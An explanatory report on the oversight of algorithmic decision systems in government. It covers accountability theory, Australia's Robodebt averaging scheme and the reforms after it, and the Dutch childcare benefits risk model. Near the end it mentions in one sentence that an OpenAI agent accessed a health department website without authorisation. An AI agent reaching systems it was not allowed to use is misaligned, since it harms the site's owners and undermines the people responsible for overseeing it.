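# Overseeing the algorithms that governments and organisations use to make decisions

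## What algorithmic governance is and what overseeing it involves

Algorithmic governance is the use of software to steer people, sort them or make decisions about them. Tax offices use it to choose which returns to examine, welfare agencies to work out who receives a benefit, employers to screen job applicants, and banks to judge who gets credit. The software may be a few lines of arithmetic or a machine-learning model, which derives its own rules from past examples. An algorithmic decision system is software that makes a decision about people or produces an output that an official or manager can base one on.

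Gritsenko and Wood (2022), in *Algorithmic governance*, note that the term has no common definition, but that most writers place the subject at the intersection of digital records, large datasets and government through technology. Some scholars prefer the narrower term "algorithmic regulation", which Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, apply to sustained, deliberate attempts to influence behaviour or manage risk through algorithmic decisions.

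*Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet* (Latzer and Just, 2020) distinguishes governance by algorithms, which is how software steers people and with what effects, from governance of algorithms, which is how people control, shape and regulate the software. Latzer and Just had search engines and recommendation services in mind, but the distinction also applies to a benefits office, where software that stops a payment is an example of the first and an auditor's examination of that software is an example of the second. Oversight is part of the governance of algorithms. It consists of the arrangements by which someone other than a system's operators can learn what the system does, question it, and have it changed or stopped.

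### One benefit claim, four kinds of system

Suppose a cleaner whose hours change from month to month claims a housing benefit. The agency could handle the claim with very different software.

The simplest kind of algorithm is a fixed rule. The program takes the cleaner's declared income, subtracts a set share of it from the maximum payment, and pays the rest. Anyone who has the rule can check the answer by hand. A simple rule can still be a bad one. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule that calculated welfare debts from averaged income.

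The agency might instead use a risk score. A model compares each claim with past claims in which inspectors found errors, and gives it a number that ranks how likely it is to contain one. Files with high scores go to an inspector. The score affects who is investigated, which can itself be unpleasant, but doesn't change the payment. For example, the agency might receive 10,000 claims, 500 of which contain errors. If inspectors open the 1,000 files with the highest scores and find 300 errors, that is a good result by one standard, since 1,000 files picked at random would contain only about 50. But the inspectors also investigated 700 people whose claims had no errors, and these cases are called false positives.

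A third kind of system recommends a decision, such as refusing a claim, and an official accepts or overrides the recommendation. In a fully automated system, the software refuses the claim and sends the letter without an official reading the file.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher classifies systems by the role humans play in them, using terms from the debate about military drones. His example is tax enforcement. With a human "in the loop", the software picks people to audit only when an official asks it to. With a human "on the loop", it searches records continuously and issues recommendations, or even court summonses, and officials decide whether to act on them. With humans "out of the loop", the software's output reaches the taxpayer without any human intervening.

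Most public bodies that use algorithms have kept a person involved, either to make the decision or to supervise the system. Busuioc (2020) observes in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that public-sector algorithms mostly inform human decisions, so overseers need to examine both how the software arrived at its output and what the official did with it. A sound score can still lead to a bad decision if the official treats it as proof.

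### Why organisations adopt these systems

The most obvious reason to use algorithms is the volume of work. Danaher notes that tax authorities are often short of staff and money, and that their staff cannot always see connections between separate pools of financial records. Software can search those pools without fatigue. Busuioc also attributes much public-sector adoption to staff shortages and budget cuts. Latzer and Just add lower transaction costs and the ease of extending a system to more cases, but note that research on the benefits is scarcer and more general than research on the harms.

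Fixed rules also make decisions more consistent, because two identical claims get the same answer whichever office receives them. Danaher notes that statistical methods have made better predictions than human experts in certain fields. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities, because it leaves less room for the unconscious prejudices of police officers and officials. Zarsky also suspects that some of the unease about automated profiling comes from privileged people who could count on human officials to favour them.

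Danaher does not endorse this last argument. Prejudice can enter when people translate a task into step-by-step instructions, when they turn those instructions into code, or through the data. Busuioc gives the example of software that predicts where crime will occur. If it wrongly marks a neighbourhood as dangerous, the police send more officers there, the officers make more arrests, and the arrests become new data that appear to confirm the prediction. A benefits agency could create the same loop if it inspected mainly one kind of claimant and then trained its next model on the results.

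### Why they are hard to oversee

Some models are opaque even to their makers. A neural network passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, sometimes with millions of adjustable weights, and its engineers may be unable to say which facts about a person produced the result. Other models are opaque because a company keeps them secret. The provider builds or sells a system, and the deployer is the agency or company that uses it. A deployer may know little about what it has bought. Busuioc notes that trade-secret exemptions limit what outsiders can obtain under American freedom of information law and European data protection law.

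The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. Its maker did not disclose how it worked. Journalists at ProPublica compared people's scores with what those people later did, and found what they described as bias against Black defendants. The company disputed the finding, citing a different standard of fairness. The public argument about what fairness should mean in a criminal court took place after the courts had started using the product, and largely among computer scientists.

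Secrecy and complexity seem to have added very little accuracy in this case, which makes them harder to accept. Busuioc cites research in which simple models with two or three inputs predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. A court or agency that buys an opaque model could often have chosen a transparent one instead.

A faulty rule in an algorithm repeats its mistake in every case it applies to, so it can harm more people than a careless official, who affects only the cases they handle.

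It can also be hard to tell who is to blame for a decision. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which a policy passes through so many committees and desks that outsiders cannot work out who contributed what. Software involves even more people. In the housing benefit example, a ministry wrote the policy, a vendor trained the model, a manager decided that inspectors would open 1,000 files, and a caseworker signed the letter. The manager's choice looks technical, but it is also a decision about how many honest people the agency is willing to investigate. For that reason, Busuioc treats system designers as policymakers, whether or not anyone gave them that role.

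### Danaher's legitimacy argument

If Danaher is right, opacity is worse than a practical nuisance. The word "algocracy" comes from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who used it for organisations in which algorithms structure what people do, as prices do in a market and laws do in a bureaucracy. Danaher is worried about ordinary public bodies coming to depend on software when they make coercive decisions, not about machines seizing power.

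Such decisions need legitimacy, the property that gives a public decision-making process rightful authority over people. Some philosophers find it entirely in results. Others find it in the procedure, for example in whether the people affected can understand it and contribute to it. Danaher thinks both count. Results alone might justify cruelty to witnesses, if cruelty made verdicts more accurate, and procedure alone might justify a courteous process that led to terrible decisions. The argument itself is then short:

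1. A legitimate decision-making procedure must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves people less able to do either.
3. Reliance on these systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher modelled this on the philosopher David Estlund's case against "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that even if an expert elite would reach better outcomes, the rest of the population may be unable to follow its reasons and may fairly object to its power on those grounds.

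One objection to the first premise is that a rough understanding is enough, and taxpayers already know that the software looks for likely evaders. Danaher answers that respecting citizens as moral equals requires letting them scrutinise the factors that count against them, though they need not understand every detail. An objection to the second premise is that engineers could build systems that people can follow. Danaher accepts this in principle but doubts it in practice because of commercial and official secrecy, because machine learning is hard to interpret, and because programs are built on other programs until no individual understands the whole.

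Danaher does not expect human review to solve the problem either. A reviewer cannot second-guess a model that no human can interpret. Where experts can interpret it, citizens and judges have to take the experts' word for it, which is epistocracy again. Danaher reaches a gloomy conclusion but would not scrap the systems, since that would mean losing better tax collection and perhaps fairer treatment.

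*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues instead that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights and of the duties that officials owe. For Danaher, a welfare model that nobody can explain is objectionable even if all its decisions are correct, whereas on this view a critic has to show which right the model violated, such as a claimant's right to contest a refusal.

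Danaher's second premise is also much truer of complex or secret models than of arithmetic that anyone can check. A published benefit formula, for example, is easier to follow than the judgement of a caseworker who keeps no notes, so Danaher's argument is weak against such a formula.

### Accountability and its three questions

On either view, a claimant needs somebody who can find out the reasons for a decision and do something about them. Accountability provides this, at least in Bovens's narrow sense of a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is an official or organisation with a duty to explain its conduct to the forum, which may be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The forum receives information, asks questions and reaches a judgement, after which the actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a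 ruined reputation.

Software cannot be the actor here. Busuioc places responsibility with the people and organisations that build, buy and use it.

Bovens insists that accountability include the possibility of consequences, because without it an agency is only handing out information. Transparency falls short of accountability because an agency can publish a great deal that no particular body has the job of reading. Consultation before a policy begins also falls short, since nobody has yet had to answer for anything. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices can usually expose a failure and recommend a remedy but cannot enforce it. They rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the agency.

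This gives three questions to ask about any algorithmic decision system:

- Who could find out what it was doing?
- Who could demand reasons?
- Who could compel a change?

Learning that an algorithm is in use, getting an explanation of it and stopping it often depend on different people. A journalist may learn from a leaked file that an agency scores benefit claims, but have no way to make the agency explain how. An audit office may get the explanation but have no power to stop the scoring. A court may have that power, but can use it only once someone brings a case, and people who don't know they have been scored rarely sue.

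### From ethics guidelines to instruments

Many organisations first tried a gentler approach, publishing ethical principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, while no African or South American country had a document of its own in the collection.

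No principle appeared in all 84 texts, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, meaning the avoidance of harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The texts agreed less than these counts suggest. Those that called for transparency differed over how to achieve it and whether an organisation should disclose its source code, its use of data, the system's limitations, or merely the fact that it used AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

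In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that such lists would achieve little by themselves. They closely resemble the principles of medical ethics, but medicine has much that AI development lacks. Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to serve the patient's interests. Their profession has debated for centuries what a good doctor does, and its ethics committees and professional boards have experience turning principles into rules for particular cases. A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise, while a software developer who ignores a company's AI principles usually risks nothing comparable.

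Vagueness makes this worse, because everyone can sign up to "fairness" without committing to a particular view of what is fair, and the disagreement emerges only when a developer has to build something. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis which found that professional codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them. Unenforced principles may do some harm by reassuring the public and giving lawmakers a reason not to act.

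The comparison with medicine fits some organisations that use algorithms better than others. Mittelstadt concedes that public institutions may already have an implicit commitment to the public interest, so a welfare agency's position differs somewhat from a software company's, although the agency may well buy its model from such a company.

Principles can still serve as a yardstick. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that a company's internal auditors check a system against the company's declared principles before release, and the drug maker AstraZeneca later volunteered for an ethics-based audit of its own. Governments, meanwhile, were losing faith in self-regulation. Ulbricht and Yeung recall that in 2016 many people considered voluntary restraint by the technology industry sufficient; five years later they saw an emerging consensus for independent, external regulation.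 The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, in *Algorithmic Accountability for the Public Sector* (2021), studied the first wave of government policies, which ran from legally binding commitments to voluntary guidelines. The main instruments are these:

- **Impact assessment:** a structured account, normally made before use, of whom a system may harm and what the deployer will do about it.
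- **Algorithm register:** a public list of the algorithmic systems that an authority uses, with set facts about each.
- **Audit:** an examination of a system, or of the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria; a bias audit compares a system's results across groups such as men and women.
- **Human oversight:** a person's review of a system's outputs, with power to reject or override them.
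- **Appeal:** a route by which someone can have another official, a tribunal or a court reconsider a decision, often without any effect on the system that produced it.

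## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the reforms that followed

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, began automating its debt claims in 2015 under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The country already had government lawyers, an ombudsman and an appeals tribunal to catch unlawful decisions, but the scheme ran until late 2019. Through it, the government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money. The scheme used software far simpler than the models that worry Danaher, with a division as its main step.

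### How averaging produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients report those earnings to Centrelink. The tax office has its own record, but of a person's income over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt combined the two roughly as follows, going by the description in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025):

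1. Centrelink compared the income a person had reported with the income in the tax office's records.
2. Where the two differed, it sent the person a notice to check, confirm or update the figures.
3. If it had no evidence of when the person earned the money, the system spread the tax-office total evenly over the fortnights.
4. The system recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned that average every fortnight, and Centrelink claimed the difference as a debt.

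Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for six months, or A$13,000 in total, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the next six months, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the A$13,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights (working) | Last 13 fortnights (on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |

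In a simplified example with an invented payment rate and income test, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The person has no income, so they are entitled to the full A$600. The system wrongly uses an income of A$500 a fortnight, which reduces the entitlement to A$400. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$200 in each of 13 fortnights, for a total debt of A$2,600, when the person owes nothing.

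A second person earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year and falsely reported earning nothing while on the benefit. Centrelink did overpay this person, by A$2,600. The tax office's annual total is A$13,000 for both people, so no one can tell from that total alone which of them was overpaid.

Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that the assumption of steady earnings is wrong for many people who don't work standard full-time hours. It is wrong for students in particular, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

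The scheme was unlawful because averaging did not comply with the method the law set out for calculating a person's income. A 2001 provision already allowed the head of the department to use computer programs to make social security decisions. Averaging would also have been unlawful if clerks had done it by hand, but they would have completed far fewer calculations.

### How recipients came to carry the burden of proof

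Whoever claims a debt normally has to show that it exists, but under Robodebt, Centrelink asserted the debt and the recipient had to disprove it. The person in the example would have needed payslips or bank statements showing that the work stopped after six months. A 2016 law had also removed the six-year limit on recovering such debts in court, so the job in question might have been many years earlier.

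Many recipients could not answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Centrelink had "vulnerability indicators" that should have kept some of them out of the scheme, but these often lapsed and staff applied them inconsistently. Centrelink handed some cases to private debt collectors, who had incentives to mention Centrelink's enforcement powers, and it recovered other debts by taking people's tax refunds.

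A recipient who never replied could therefore end up with the same debt as one who had actually concealed income, and the people least able to deal with paperwork were the most likely to lose out.

### The number of people and the cost

Centrelink started about 1.15 million reviews, according to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). About 220,000 date from before 2017 and the rest from later versions of the scheme. Not every review led to a debt, and one person could have several. The government puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

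One of them was Katherine Prygodicz, a Sydney woman whom the government twice pursued for a debt of more than A$14,000. In 2019 she launched a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position. The parties settled in 2020. The government refunded what people had paid, mostly late that year, and cancelled what they still owed. It distributed about A$112 million more in 2022. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* explains that this money resembled the interest people could have earned, so the payments did not compensate anyone for the distress.

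The second Robodebt settlement depended on important evidence that the government had to produce to the public inquiry. The claimants' lawyers had not seen this evidence when they agreed to the first settlement. They went back to court in 2024, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the first sum. SBS News (2026), in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion.

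The claimants' side proposed to the court that A$71 million go to the company that funded the litigation, which would leave an average of about A$3,200 per claimant. Someone who had repaid a false debt could take a fixed payment of between A$750 and A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a personal injury such as a psychiatric illness. Some Robodebt victims died by suicide, and the settlement also covers close relatives who became ill after a death to which a false debt contributed. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments and mid-2028 as the start of individually assessed payments, more than 13 years after the first pilot.

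### Why the existing checks failed

Legal advice should have stopped the scheme before it started. The proposal went to a Cabinet committee in 2015 as a way to save money. *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026 by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body that investigates public officials, concludes that an official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues in the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the submission. In 2018 the head of the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, raised concerns with the department's chief lawyer about whether the scheme was lawful, but it continued into 2019.

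The public inquiry recommended several changes to how departments handle legal advice. Every new policy proposal would have to state whether it needed a change in the law, and include any legal advice on the question when it went to Cabinet. Departments would also have to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they hadn't, which would make it harder to set aside unwelcome advice. The government accepted most of this, but preferred to give ministers summaries of the legal issues rather than the advice itself. That seems a weakness, because officials would still control what Cabinet learns, and part of the problem in 2015 was that officials misled other officials.

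The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into Robodebt in early 2017. Its report made eight recommendations, all of which the agency accepted. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2021), they covered matters such as clearer letters, staff training, help for vulnerable people and a gradual approach to any further rollout. These changes would have improved how the scheme treated people, but they did not address whether averaging was lawful. The NACC found that a second official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation, which may be one reason for the omission. An ombudsman who relies on an agency's cooperation is poorly placed to discover what the agency conceals.

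Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and a number of them won. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected the use of averaged income. But the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily find or cite them. Nor did Centrelink appeal against the decisions, which might have produced a more authoritative ruling. Each successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt, and Centrelink kept using the same formula to raise debts against other people.

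Ministers could have stopped the scheme at any point. It was drawing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and the inquiry found that its "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent" at the beginning of 2017. About four-fifths of the reviews came after that. In December 2016 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, told benefit recipients on national television, "We will find you, we will track you down", and warned that they might go to prison. The Goulburn Post reported that the inquiry accused Tudge of using the media to discourage criticism. The inquiry also found that another minister, Christian Porter, should at least have asked the department for any legal advice it had on the scheme.

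Responsibility at the top remains in dispute. The inquiry alleged that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, misled Cabinet about the proposal. The NACC examined Morrison and five officials, and found that only Withnell and Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, takes this to clear him of the Cabinet allegation too. Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted on the NACC's findings, because it judged the admissible evidence insufficient to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made to its investigators cannot be used in a criminal trial.

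### How the scheme ended

A court challenge succeeded after the other checks had failed. Deanna Amato, a recipient whose debt was based on averaging, challenged it in the Federal Court in 2019. The Commonwealth did not defend the method at trial. According to BTW Media, it accepted that averaged tax data alone could not lawfully establish the debt and consented to court orders against itself. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, and in 2020 it reduced existing debts of this kind to zero.

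No judge ruled on the whole scheme after a contested trial, although ministers of the next government have often said that the court found it unlawful. The threat of such a ruling was enough to make the government back down, which makes it more frustrating that no case reached that point for four years.

### What the Royal Commission recommended

A new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, under the former judge Catherine Holmes. Holmes reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The evidence suggested that welfare fraud, which ministers had talked about for years, was minuscule.

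The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) contains 57 recommendations by its own count. Most concern the public service, its lawyers and its treatment of claimants. Two concern automation directly. In recommendation 17.1, Holmes asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, under which:

- people affected by an automated decision would have a clear path to a review;
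- departments would state on their websites that they use automated decision-making and explain in plain language how it works;
- departments would make business rules and algorithms available, so that independent experts could examine them.

In recommendation 17.2, Holmes asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. This body would examine the systems' technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use for clients.

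The duty to publish the rules would probably have done the most to stop Robodebt. A welfare lawyer who read "divide the annual income by 26" would have seen the problem in minutes. A technical auditor might have missed it, because the software worked as its designers intended and would have passed a test for coding errors. An audit body of the kind in 17.2 would need to check both that the rule is lawful and that the program follows it.

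The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023, but they asked it only to "consider" something, and it promised little more than to consider opportunities for legislative reform and setting up or expanding a body. It acted faster on other reforms. The NACC reports that the government has implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The government also restored the Administrative Review Council, which advises on official decision-making.

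### Preparing a legal framework

The Attorney-General's Department took charge of the framework and consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025. Its paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), identified 46 Acts that authorise automated decisions. Parliament had added these provisions one at a time since 2001, some with safeguards and others with only the permission to automate. Most of the systems in use were relatively simple and rule-based, such as a program that calculates a payment from a formula in the law.

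The department saw advantages in automation because legislation is complicated and changes often, and staff turnover is high, so well-designed software can help agencies apply the rules correctly. But the paper also warned that a program can misstate the law, and that automating a decision that requires discretion can mean applying fixed criteria to people who deserve individual consideration. The consultation drew 41 submissions and 20 survey responses. Participants wanted agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them clearly and let a human correct mistakes. In the meantime, the existing provisions stayed in force.

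New legislation now gets somewhat closer attention. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, advises departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), last updated on 5 March, that a computer system needs express legal authority to make a decision under an Act. The law must also name the position of the person responsible, usually the minister or agency head, and treat the computer's decision as that person's own. Departments should consult the Attorney-General's Department first, particularly if the decision involves judgement, and should include transparency requirements and safeguards in the legislation.

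Naming a responsible person solves part of the "many hands" problem that Bovens described. It may not change much in practice, since a department head will never see most of the decisions that legally count as theirs. The note is guidance, not law, and it doesn't change the provisions already in force.

### What agencies disclose

Robodebt's victims could not easily learn how Centrelink had worked out their debts. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) checked whether 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions publicly disclosed any use of automated decision-making. OAIC staff searched each agency's website much as a member of the public would, looking for disclosures in the operational information that freedom of information law requires agencies to publish under the Information Publication Scheme.

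Four of the 23 agencies (17%) disclosed that they used automated decision-making. Nine more mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it at all. None had published a policy or guidelines on its use. One agency said it had a policy, but the OAIC could not find it on the agency's website.

The 83% of agencies that did not disclose automation were not necessarily hiding something, because an agency may have authority to automate and never use it. The OAIC did not ask the agencies what they actually did, and it found outside evidence of undisclosed use at only a couple of them. It is more worrying that none of the four agencies that did disclose their use explained clearly how the automation worked. One of these, Services Australia, which is now responsible for Centrelink, does at least have a web page about its automation and describes three broad types.

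The review also exposed a gap between rules about AI and rules about automation. One regulator stated on its website that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, but the OAIC found elsewhere that it calculated fees automatically. Both can be true because a fee calculator need not use AI, but Robodebt did not use AI either. The OAIC therefore recommended that agencies disclose every type of automated decision-making, including simple calculators, and list the decisions involved. Some other governments collect this information in a public register.

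### Disputes over aged care and disability support

A new dispute began before the framework was finished. In November 2025 the health department made its Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory for older people seeking government-funded care. Human assessors interview the person and enter the data, and the tool assigns a level of funding. Assessors could not override the result even if they thought it was wrong.

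According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened received a lower level of support. By mid-2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review, and the Ombudsman was investigating complaints. These requests count dissatisfied people rather than corrected decisions, so they don't establish how often the tool is wrong. But the complaint about overrides does not depend on the error rate. If a trained assessor is sitting with a frail person and can see that the result makes no sense, it is hard to justify forbidding the assessor to change it.

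A coalition of senators passed a bill through the upper house to make the tool support professional judgement instead of replacing it. According to the independent MP Kate Chaney, the government then made a partial concession, allowing changes where a result is "clearly incorrect". She called this "damage control". The concession doesn't cover cases where an assessor thinks the tool is probably wrong but cannot call the error clear. It is unclear whether assessors would use a wider power well.

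A similar argument concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. A 2026 government bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which its explanatory memorandum defines to include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that the minister could then automate decisions that ordinarily need human judgement, and that this would make those decisions harder to challenge. The Attorney-General's Department had singled out such discretionary decisions as risky in 2024. Ross Joyce of the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations told The Medical Republic (*No more Robodebt*) that people must always have human oversight and a meaningful right to human review.

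### Proposals and duties at the end of 2026

In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. This mostly renewed an earlier promise, since the government had accepted recommendation 17.1 in 2023 and consulted on a framework in 2024.

Kate Chaney MP tried to speed up reform on 7 September with a private member's bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). Its main duties would require agencies to be open about where they use automated decision-making and to have human oversight of high-risk decisions, with power to override the system. People affected by high-risk decisions would also get a right to a fast review. Chaney presents the bill as putting both automation recommendations into law. It would apply to every federal agency, so people who receive disability support would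 not have to wait for a scandal to get the protection that older people had won in part.

A binding change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when the Privacy Act will start requiring organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. Pollock (2026), in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, explains that the duty covers programs that use personal information to make decisions which could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must set out the kinds of information used and the types of decision made. This should help journalists and advocacy groups find systems, but it would have done very little for Robodebt victims, because a general statement that Centrelink uses tax data to calculate debts would not have revealed the averaging. In 2023 the government also promised individuals a right to request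 meaningful information about how such decisions are made, which would be more useful to someone with a debt notice.

The most eye-catching proposal addresses a different problem from Robodebt. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a health department website without authorisation, and in November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose fines. The regulator would enforce standards on companies that develop the most advanced AI models (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026), so it would not cover a welfare agency that averages a person's annual income across fortnights, as Robodebt did.

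## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the state auditors' checks on algorithms

In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch government wrongly pursued tens of thousands of people for money, much as Australia's did in Robodebt. The Australian formula itself produced the false debts, whereas the Dutch machine-learning model chose some of the claims that officials would check. Most of the damage in the Netherlands came from what officials did next and from a very strict law on repayment. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. That month the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, published a method for examining government algorithms, and auditors elsewhere have since drawn on it.

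### How the model chose claims

Dutch parents who work or study can claim a benefit that covers between a third and 96% of their childcare costs, depending on income. Toeslagen, the benefits department of the tax authority, pays it and checks the claims. In 2013 it began using a risk model, a self-learning algorithm that estimated from dozens of indicators, such as the number of children, how likely a claim was to be wrong. The fullest description of how it worked is in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch data protection authority's decision to fine the finance minister:

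1. Every month the model gave a risk score to all new claims and changes to existing ones.
2. It sent the 100 claims with the highest scores to Toeslagen's staff.
3. An employee examined each of these by hand, while the other claims could go through automatically.

From March 2016 or earlier until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. In combination with other indicators, not being Dutch could raise the score and lead to a check. Toeslagen had added this indicator because of what inspectors had found in the past. Basing an indicator on past findings risks the self-confirming loop that Busuioc described in predictive policing.

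Toeslagen needed some information about nationality, because foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. The authority objected because a more precise indicator was available. Toeslagen could have checked whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, or EU nationality and a registered Dutch address, or another nationality and a valid residence permit. A Polish nurse registered in Utrecht would meet that test, as a Dutch colleague would, but the model counted the nurse as non-Dutch.

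According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the model treated anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, whatever other nationality they had, although some press accounts describe dual nationality as a major risk factor in the model. Dual nationals came under suspicion because of database searches that officials ran themselves when looking for organised fraud. In 2014 officials searched for everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit, and found 6,074 people who had claimed for childcare. A similar search for Bulgarians found 363. Both searches could include people who were also Dutch. Officials ran another 213 searches between May 2018 and February 2019, and asked for nationality in every one. The authority found no sign in the results that nationality helped to detect fraud.

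The model also selected too few claims to explain the whole scandal. At 100 claims a month, it would have selected about 8,400 between the start of 2013 and the end of 2019. A common estimate is that the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents between 2005 and 2019. Even if every claim the model selected had led to a false accusation, the model would account for less than a third of those parents.

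### How a check became a ruinous debt

The 2005 law on means-tested benefits had no hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions when the rules produced an unreasonable result. Toeslagen interpreted the law to mean that a parent could have to repay the whole benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unreported change in income.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 90% of it, or €10,800. The parent must pay the remaining €1,200 but can prove paying only €1,000. A proportionate agency would accept costs of €11,800, recalculate the benefit as €10,620 and reclaim €180. Under the strict reading, the parent must repay the full €10,800. After three such years, the debt would be €32,400.

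Parents could end up in this position through no fault of their own. Some childminding agencies claimed the benefit for parents without collecting the parents' share, and at least one did not tell parents they had to pay it. When Toeslagen found out, it reclaimed the money from the parents. In 2010 members of parliament passed a motion asking the government to pursue the agencies instead, but the responsible minister replied that this was legally impossible. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the strict reading of the law.

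The pressure increased in 2013, after the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported that a gang had helped Bulgarians collect benefits they were not entitled to. Parliament demanded tougher action, and the tax authority set up a team to investigate childcare providers. The team assumed that 80% of the people in a suspect group were fraudulent and 20% innocent, but the tax authority had no quantitative evidence for this. In the team's best-known case, officials classed 317 clients of Dadim, an Eindhoven childminding agency, as fraudsters in April 2014. Almost all had dual nationality. A judge had found no fraud at the agency in 2012, and visits to 16 of its childminders had found nothing. The suspicions about Dadim dated from 2011, before the risk model existed.

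Officials could also label a parent's conduct as "intent or gross negligence". Parents with this label could not use the usual repayment plan, under which debtors repaid what they could afford for two years and then had the rest of the debt written off. An internal memo from 2016 recommended applying the label automatically to anyone with a childcare debt above €3,000.

Removing nationality from the model in 2018 changed who was likely to be checked, but not what could happen to them afterwards. Even with an unbiased model, parents could still have had to repay €10,800 over a missing €200. Under a proportionate law, the biased model would still have discriminated against foreigners, but the usual result would have been an extra check and perhaps a small bill.

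### Who uncovered the scandal

Parents and their lawyers had to fight the debts case by case for years, and the Council of State sided with the tax authority. Some of the tax authority's own staff also objected, but their warnings did not change the policy. An employee who handled parents' complaints from 2014 to 2016 repeatedly warned a supervisor that the department was treating them unfairly. Sandra Palmen, an in-house lawyer, reported unlawful conduct in 2017.

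In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 parents in the Dadim case and recommended compensation. This went further than the Australian ombudsman's report on Robodebt that year. But most of the public learned of the affair only in September 2018, when RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw reported on it. The Socialist Party then opened a hotline and in August 2019 gave the responsible junior minister, Menno Snel, a dossier based on 280 complaints.

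In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that the tax authority could consider in each case whether a repayment was proportionate. This required no change in the law. Much of the harshness had come from how officials and judges chose to interpret it, so the earlier rulings are hard to excuse.

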